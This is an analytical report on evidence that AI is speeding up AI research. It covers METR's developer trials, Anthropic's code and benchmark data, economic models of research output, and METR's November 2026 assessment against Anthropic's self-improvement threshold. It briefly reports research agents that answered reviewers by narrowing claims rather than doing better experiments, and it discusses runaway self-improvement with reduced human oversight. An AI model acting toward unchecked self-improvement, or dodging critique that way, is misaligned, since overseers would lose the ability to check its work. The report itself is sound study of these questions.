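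In the loop with a total elasticity of 1.3, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1.23. If each doubling also improves broad capability, but by a quarter less than the previous doubling did, then the growth rate of broad capability is multiplied by 0.75 × 1.23, or 0.92, with every doubling. Broad capability, and with it AI's usefulness in the wider economy, therefore grows more and more slowly even though algorithms improve faster and faster.

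Benchmarks would probably show the acceleration but not the slowdown, because so many of them test mathematics and programming. The calibration has the same weakness, because its measure of capability is an index built from benchmarks. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, although benchmark scores rose enormously in that time. Slow adoption could also explain this, so the survey does not show that the models lacked the necessary abilities.

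Narrow progress could quickly become broad. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would help in fields where data is scarce.

The economic effects could also arrive suddenly without any acceleration in AI. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, notes that a technology often does little for an industry until it becomes good enough to be worth adopting, and then productivity rises quickly for a time. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines. If AI follows the same pattern, steady improvement could transform one industry after another as AI became good enough for each, even if the self-improvement loop never sustained itself.

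## How much AI speeds up the people who build it

The rough calculation that the self-improvement loop does not yet sustain itself relied on Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much more productive AI made them. Such estimates tend to be large. Experiments that timed programmers doing their own work have found much smaller effects, and at first found that AI slowed them down.

### The 2025 trial

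In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

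The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning 38%.

Earlier experiments had also found that AI helped. In one, developers worked 56% faster with AI, but they were building a basic web server, a small job that resembles a lot of the code models learn from. Others counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can increase without more work being done. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by having developers choose real tasks before the coin toss and then comparing completion times.

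The study's setting was unusual, though. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects had strict standards, and more than half of the developers had never used Cursor. Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows programmers down elsewhere, or that later models would slow these developers down. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. The result is certainly out of date as a measure of what AI can do. But developers may still misjudge their own speed, because a better model doesn't make it easier to guess how long a task would have taken without it.

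### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for the new developers was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference, based on the raw data.

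METR thinks the true gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

Omitting a few such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, the researchers will find no effect.

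METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Those who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR therefore treats its data as very weak evidence of how much AI sped developers up. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour AI. That is well below the multiples developers report, but any such correction depends on guesses about the gains on tasks nobody submitted.

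The refusals show that developers value AI highly, but not how much it speeds them up, since the developers in the first trial had also been sure that it helped.

### What the companies count

AI companies have published several measures of their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers lines that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic executives have also quoted 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures how much faster engineers work. Even if Claude wrote all the code, they would be no faster if they spent all the time they saved on correcting it.

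Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Some of the extra output is work that people would not otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so Claude did not save anyone four years of work.

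Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was and should not be taken as a real gain in training speed. The comparison between models is sounder, since they all faced the same task. But the test is still a benchmark with a fixed goal and an automatic score, which most research decisions lack.

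Anthropic tried to test such decisions too. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models' judgement improved, if Claude is a reliable judge. But the percentages are weak evidence of whether models have better judgement than researchers, because they depend heavily on which moments Anthropic picked.

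In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern". The paper defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

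By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent gets done. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. Each researcher was running more experiments than ever before, but researchers also had much more computing power. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures.

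### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies about research. Researchers also read, think, plan experiments and talk to one another, and more code does not replace all of that. He started from a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median answer of the people he asked, and assumed that AI did not help with any other work. An eightfold increase in code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The multiplier would be about 1.7 if researchers had spent a quarter of their time coding, and about 4.8 if they had spent three-quarters.

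The formula also assumes a particular degree to which code can substitute for other work, but changing that assumption has little effect on the result. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other work and spend only 17% of it on coding. For them to produce eight times as much code in that time, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast. With the many hours this frees for other work, the result is 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers spend 95% of their time on it, AI has made coding only about four times as fast, and the result is 3.1. When Kwa allowed for AI speeding up routine code more than important code, he got 2.3 to 2.7.

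A more serious problem is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as it was, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the gain in research to about twofold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise, because Anthropic's output per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by mid-2026, when Claude was already writing most of the code. But researchers may also be writing things of little use because they are now so easy to make. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams the dependencies among all the tasks in a project.

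Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague who worked on the 2025 trial, objects that Kwa relies too much on a single number. Rush suggests that if the code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. By Kwa's formula, that would make researchers about 1.6 times as productive.

Even a correct figure for how much AI speeds up researchers would overstate its effect on AI progress, which also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt: raise the researchers' speedup to the power of 0.55 to get the speedup in progress. If researchers work 2.8 times as fast, progress is about 1.8 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace. An eightfold increase in code, a self-reported fourfold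 gain and a pace less than twice as fast could therefore all be accurate for the same company.

### More code to review

Outside the AI companies, too, programming activity has grown faster than evidence of its value. Programmers recorded about a billion changes in 2025 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. By mid-2026, they and their AI agents were recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. The world is very unlikely to be getting fourteen times as much useful software.

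Part of the difference goes into checking and repair. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. Code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now has Claude read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

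Code that passes automatic tests still needs review. METR's *Notes* summarise a March 2026 study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. A company that counted every passing solution would have put its agents' useful output at roughly double the true figure.

Academic research shows a similar pattern. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) counted papers in a large public archive and found that the number had grown fastest in AI. The papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and output per author had risen mostly because groups of co-authors had grown. These are crude measures of scientific value, but they would probably have shown a large increase in results per paper.

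### Giving an agent an unpublished research question

Most tests of AI's ability to do research give an agent a score to improve. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers do not know who wrote them. This is closer to real research, but conference reviewing is unreliable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

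*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a third method, called a shadow evaluation. An AI agent was given the main research question from each of two NeurIPS submissions. The submissions were unpublished, so the agent could not find their results online. The original authors then judged the agent's paper as they would any submission. They had spent months on the question, so an answer that only looked plausible was unlikely to convince them.

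One question was about the structure of the personas language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables and spreadsheets no longer resembles the data the model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues granted the sixth day as an extension because they wanted to see the best the agents could do.

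Both papers failed clearly. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the data paper a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

The agents were good at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and got past nearly every technical obstacle without help, including four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Nine of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and both reviewers recognised their own early approaches in them.

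The agents ran into trouble when those ideas did not work. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The data agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours after small tests, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the task could not be done. Their AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Neither started over, though each finished with more than half of its model credits unused. Both also ignored the conference's nine-page limit, which alone would have been enough to get their papers rejected.

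Kirgis and colleagues found no invented or concealed results. The agents had dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them.

A repeat of the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, gave much the same result, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The failures were therefore not limited to one model or one piece of software. But two questions make a very small test, since an agent able to answer three-quarters of such questions would still fail both one time in sixteen. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The original authors also had far more time and computing power than the agents. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had restricted the model's help with advanced AI research. They also disclose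 that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A repeat by people who expect the opposite would therefore be useful, though the scores were so low that bias alone probably does not explain them.

Anthropic has reported a much better result from agents studying whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision it closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents could tell from the score when an approach was failing, whereas in the shadow evaluation they had to judge that for themselves.

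The two sides disagree about which kind of work matters more. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says new ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. If so, agents that fail at open-ended questions could still speed up most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the companies' progress depends on open-ended research.

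### Have discoveries accelerated?

If AI makes researchers much more productive, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, searches public records for a change of pace.

The change was sharpest in computer security. OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had six reported vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, at least 18 of them found by AI. Microsoft was on course for about 2.5 times its 2025 total, although it credited AI with only 1.3% of the 2026 reports. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly reported vulnerabilities grew by 45%, but the number that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10%. Many of the new finds may matter less, or attacks may just lag behind discoveries.

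Mathematics probably accelerated too, but it is harder to tell. Researchers posted 377 combinatorics papers in January and 743 in July. More papers may not mean more discoveries, so Cunningham and Rush also checked well-known lists of open problems. AI had helped settle three entries during the year, which they call weak evidence.

The researchers found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field closest to self-improvement. They followed seven long-running records, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of a commercial program for planning problems. AI had contributed five improvements to the language model's training time, but these made up a fairly small share of the total progress.

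Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling, given how many successes companies have announced. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities, or models may be better suited to that work. The data may also be misleading, since AI agents collected and analysed them and some mistakes probably remain. Or AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, in which case public records would not show the most important acceleration. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the training record, because that record comes from an open contest that anyone with a good model can enter.

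### How far to trust self-reports

METR surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of a week, but the gain in value is small if the display hardly matters to the project. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded (METR, 2026).

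METR's staff claimed the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

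The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how large the error can be. Developers thought AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20% when it had increased it by 19%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). Dividing the fourfold gain claimed at Anthropic by 1.5 gives 2.7, close to Kwa's result. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody has shown that the error stays the same size as the tools improve.

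Self-reports are more useful for showing the direction of change than its size. Survey respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for a year later, and over the same period METR's estimates moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up. It is reasonable to conclude that AI now helps many programmers and AI researchers, and more than it did in 2025. But judging whether AI has reached a threshold for self-sustaining progress requires an accurate estimate of its effect on research as a whole, and most self-reports measure how fast people feel they are getting through their tasks. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become, because managers see the results and have less reason to confuse working faster with being more productive.

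## METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

Surveys and trials show how fast people work with AI, which is only indirect evidence of how fast a company's models improve. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR therefore studied Anthropic's internal data on the models themselves. On November 5 it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that AI has done little to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

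### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though some particularly sensitive topics were off limits. It worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not check their scores by running its own tests.

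KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

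Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risks. He may well be right, but he also acknowledged that the details are commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have had reason to hide them even if they posed no danger.

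### A steeper line

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the general method, which estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on a single scale. Suppose one model has been tested on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C. The method can compare the models by their results on B, then use that comparison to estimate how hard A is relative to C, even though neither model was tested on both. New benchmarks can therefore replace saturated ones while scores remain comparable over time.

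METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models the public has never seen, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

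With released models alone, one could argue that the old trend had continued, apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Including Anthropic's newer, unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely. It also raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9 times, from 1.7 in Anthropic's document accompanying an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

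Toby Ord still thinks a jump explains much of the result. He argues, in an objection reported in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that, he puts the acceleration at about 1.4 times. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Anthropic had earlier measured its old trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 25.8 points a year. Subtracting the 5.8 points leaves 20, or about 1.5 times the old rate.

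METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That does not fully answer Ord, because computing power can grow at a steady average rate but reach the models in large steps, and a year that includes a large step will look unusually fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the analysis that Anthropic left in. He may be right, but outsiders cannot judge how strong the rest of the analysis was.

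The result also depends on how the index converts test scores into points. When a model goes from solving 40% of a benchmark's tasks to solving 60%, how much it has improved depends on the difficulty of the tasks in between. If they are nearly equal in difficulty, a slightly better model could solve them all, but if they range from fairly easy to very hard, the model must have improved a lot. METR tried several assumptions about how difficulty is distributed and, according to Brinsa, got accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of the assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Changing the statistical method, the benchmarks or the models included made less difference, and almost every version gave a figure near two.

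The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, so METR's overall judgement is a better guide to what is known. Most of the team settled on about twice the old pace, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20% higher than its measured pace in that period, an acceleration of 1.9 times falls to about 1.6 times.

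The industry as a whole was not progressing slowly during METR's comparison period. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score from any company began rising 90% faster in April 2024, just after that period begins. In the public record, the rate has been fairly steady since then. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 or 15 since 2024.

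Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with its competitors, which could happen without the leading models improving any faster. METR considers this possible, but also suggests that Anthropic's models may have been less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The public index also leaves out the unreleased models that raised Anthropic's figure. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but 80,000 Hours reports that he ended up convinced of the result.

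METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks that AI agents do inside their companies, but those figures measure how much work agents complete, not how quickly unreleased models are improving. A similar study of either company would help to show whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated or the company had been catching up with its competitors.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude models do better on programming tests than their overall scores suggest, and worse on mathematics, though the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. Two indices with different proportions of programming and mathematics tests could therefore show different rates of progress for the same models.

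Both kinds of test favour answers that are easy to check, and METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which leaves open whether the gains carry over to work that nobody scores (step 2). The bias could also make progress look slower than it is. METR points out that improvement in mathematics scores has not sped up much, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

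METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. The estimate is subjective, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR thinks they may have started it but could not have kept it going for a year.

If both of METR's central estimates are right, AI alone made Anthropic's pace in October about 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, which is less than a doubling. Suppose the company used to make one unit of progress a month and now makes two. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, Anthropic would make 1.2 units without it, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

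Some of the unredacted evidence comes from interviews. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the faster progress. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to program for hours on its own, which supports METR's explanation. But AI companies changed many things at once in those months, so the timing cannot establish the cause.

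Claude helped mostly as an assistant. By McCandlish's account, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although staff described early signs of more independent work in some areas. Anthropic's own measurements suggest that Claude's role is growing quickly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It was not yet working without human involvement in any area Anthropic measured.

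Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's data and found that Claude might be close to doing all of the company's research by the end of 2027. This extrapolation is risky because the tasks handed over first are usually the easiest to hand over, and the share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster the work gets done.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity were much higher than METR's estimate for the company. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and its 2025 trial had shown how badly developers can misjudge their own speed. Enthusiasm for a new model could also explain some of the rise.

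### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks a figure close to the staff's could still be right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she tried to work out how much AI must be speeding up researchers if the company's overall pace has doubled.

Cotra began with effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gain from better methods, or software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If software and computing power had each supplied half a unit of the company's progress a month, doubling the total to two units would require one and a half from software, three times as much as before. If software had supplied two-thirds of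 past progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra also gave a range of 2.5 to 3, then widened it to between 2 and 3 because she was uncertain about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Next, she assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, labour has to increase by the square of the required speed-up, so a twofold speed-up takes four times the labour and a threefold one takes nine times.

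Cotra's last step was to account for ideas becoming harder to find. Before the acceleration, hiring and additional chips made up for this. A company that progresses twice as fast uses up the easier ideas twice as fast, but its human staff grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She therefore raised her estimate to about ten times, but called it very uncertain.

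A tenfold gain of this kind would be like every researcher doing ten days' thinking, reading and programming in one day, which is much more than having ten times as many employees. Ryan Greenblatt had used a similar definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and thought even a fourfold gain very unlikely with the models of the time.

Cotra's answer is very sensitive to METR's estimate of the pace. The table applies her first two steps to different values of that estimate, on the assumption that between half and two-thirds of earlier progress came from software and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

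| Pace compared with before | Software progress compared with before | Labour required, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times (Ord's figure) | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 thus becomes about 2 to 25. If only 80% of the acceleration came from AI, and the rest from other software improvements, the figure for a doubled pace falls to about 4 or 5.

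The exponent of 0.5 matters almost as much. A doubled pace would need four to five times the labour if labour counted for two-thirds and experiments for one-third, and 16 to 27 times if those weights were reversed. Cotra also assumed that experiment compute had not grown unusually fast. METR's published statement rules out faster growth in training compute but does not mention experiment compute. If experiment compute grew faster, researchers would have needed less help from AI.

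Under other assumptions, researchers would need a much smaller speed-up, even to double the pace of progress. By the rough rule that Kwa (2026) used in July, with an exponent of 0.55, they would have to work only about 3.5 times as fast. That rule estimates overall progress directly from labour, while Cotra allowed separately for training compute and for ideas becoming harder to find. Applied to the staff's 12-fold gain, the rule implies progress nearly four times as fast, which is more than METR thinks likely. The closeness of Cotra's tenfold estimate to the staff's figure, which she found striking, is weak support for either, because equally reasonable assumptions would have put her answer far from theirs.

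### A faster pace or a compounding one

A doubled pace does not by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, which would require it to continue without extra staff or computing power. Anthropic kept adding computing power during the year, and some of the progress depended on growth in training compute, although METR ruled out a speed-up in that growth as the cause of the acceleration.

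Suppose again that software and computing power each contributed half of the old pace, and that software now contributes three times as much. If training compute stopped growing, the pace would immediately fall from twice the old rate to 1.5 times. It might then rise or fall, depending on whether better AI sped up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed it. METR's comparison of one year with an earlier period does not show which would happen.

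80,000 Hours describes compounding progress as a pattern in which two years' progress takes one year, the next two years' worth takes six months, and the two years' worth after that takes three months. But the first step would look the same if later gains were shrinking and the pace soon levelled off. Results from more generations of models would help to distinguish the two cases, especially if Anthropic reported changes in its inputs as well as the scores.

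METR found some signs that growth rates were still rising, and could not rule out much faster progress within six months. It also saw no major shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this second finding because its view changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't show that progress will keep getting faster.

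Even if the staff's estimate were accurate, it would not settle whether the loop can sustain itself. In the rough calibration of the elasticity condition, a self-sustaining loop required research effort to rise nearly 12-fold over 16 ECI points. Anthropic's best internal model is more than 16 points above the starting model, so a 12-fold gain would fall somewhat short, but a slightly higher return to research would reverse that result.

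Some forecasters nevertheless changed their views a great deal. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and now says he was seriously wrong. He says METR's assessment made him think superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build it within a year at about one in three. They had good reason to revise their estimates of AI's present effect on research. But their forecasts of superintelligence also depend on whether the acceleration compounds and whether progress extends beyond well-specified tasks, and METR's published evidence on both is much weaker.

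Mowshowitz revised his view only slightly because he thought earlier evidence already supported the same conclusion. He wants Congress to obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary. That would let outsiders examine METR's reasoning about causes and bottlenecks, which the public version mostly leaves out.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had already decided what degree of acceleration should count as a warning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, refers to "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, two conditions have to be met:

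1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research.
2. The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR compared the past year with average progress from March 2024 to October 2025, so its estimate does not exactly match the first condition. If Anthropic had progressed faster than that average for a sustained part of the period, the condition would be harder to meet. But Anthropic can also meet it by expecting its pace to double, before observing that it has. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

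In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "about two" would have been more accurate than "not yet".

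METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. In it, METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold, and it says the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Models can cross the threshold while still posing a low risk, because it is meant to give warning before they become very dangerous.

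In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had not adequately supported its conclusions about risks from automated research. The staff survey had problems with its sample size and question wording, and Anthropic had not properly considered that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. According to METR's November assessment, something like this speed-up had happened by October.

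Anthropic's share prospectus presents faster self-improvement as both a goal and a danger. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), based on the original filing of October 26, describes "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the first amendment to November 2. That week Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its self-improvement threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company said it had not yet found that any current model had crossed the threshold, and admitted that it had sometimes been slow to recognise past accelerations. It also did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build new leading models without meaningful human oversight.

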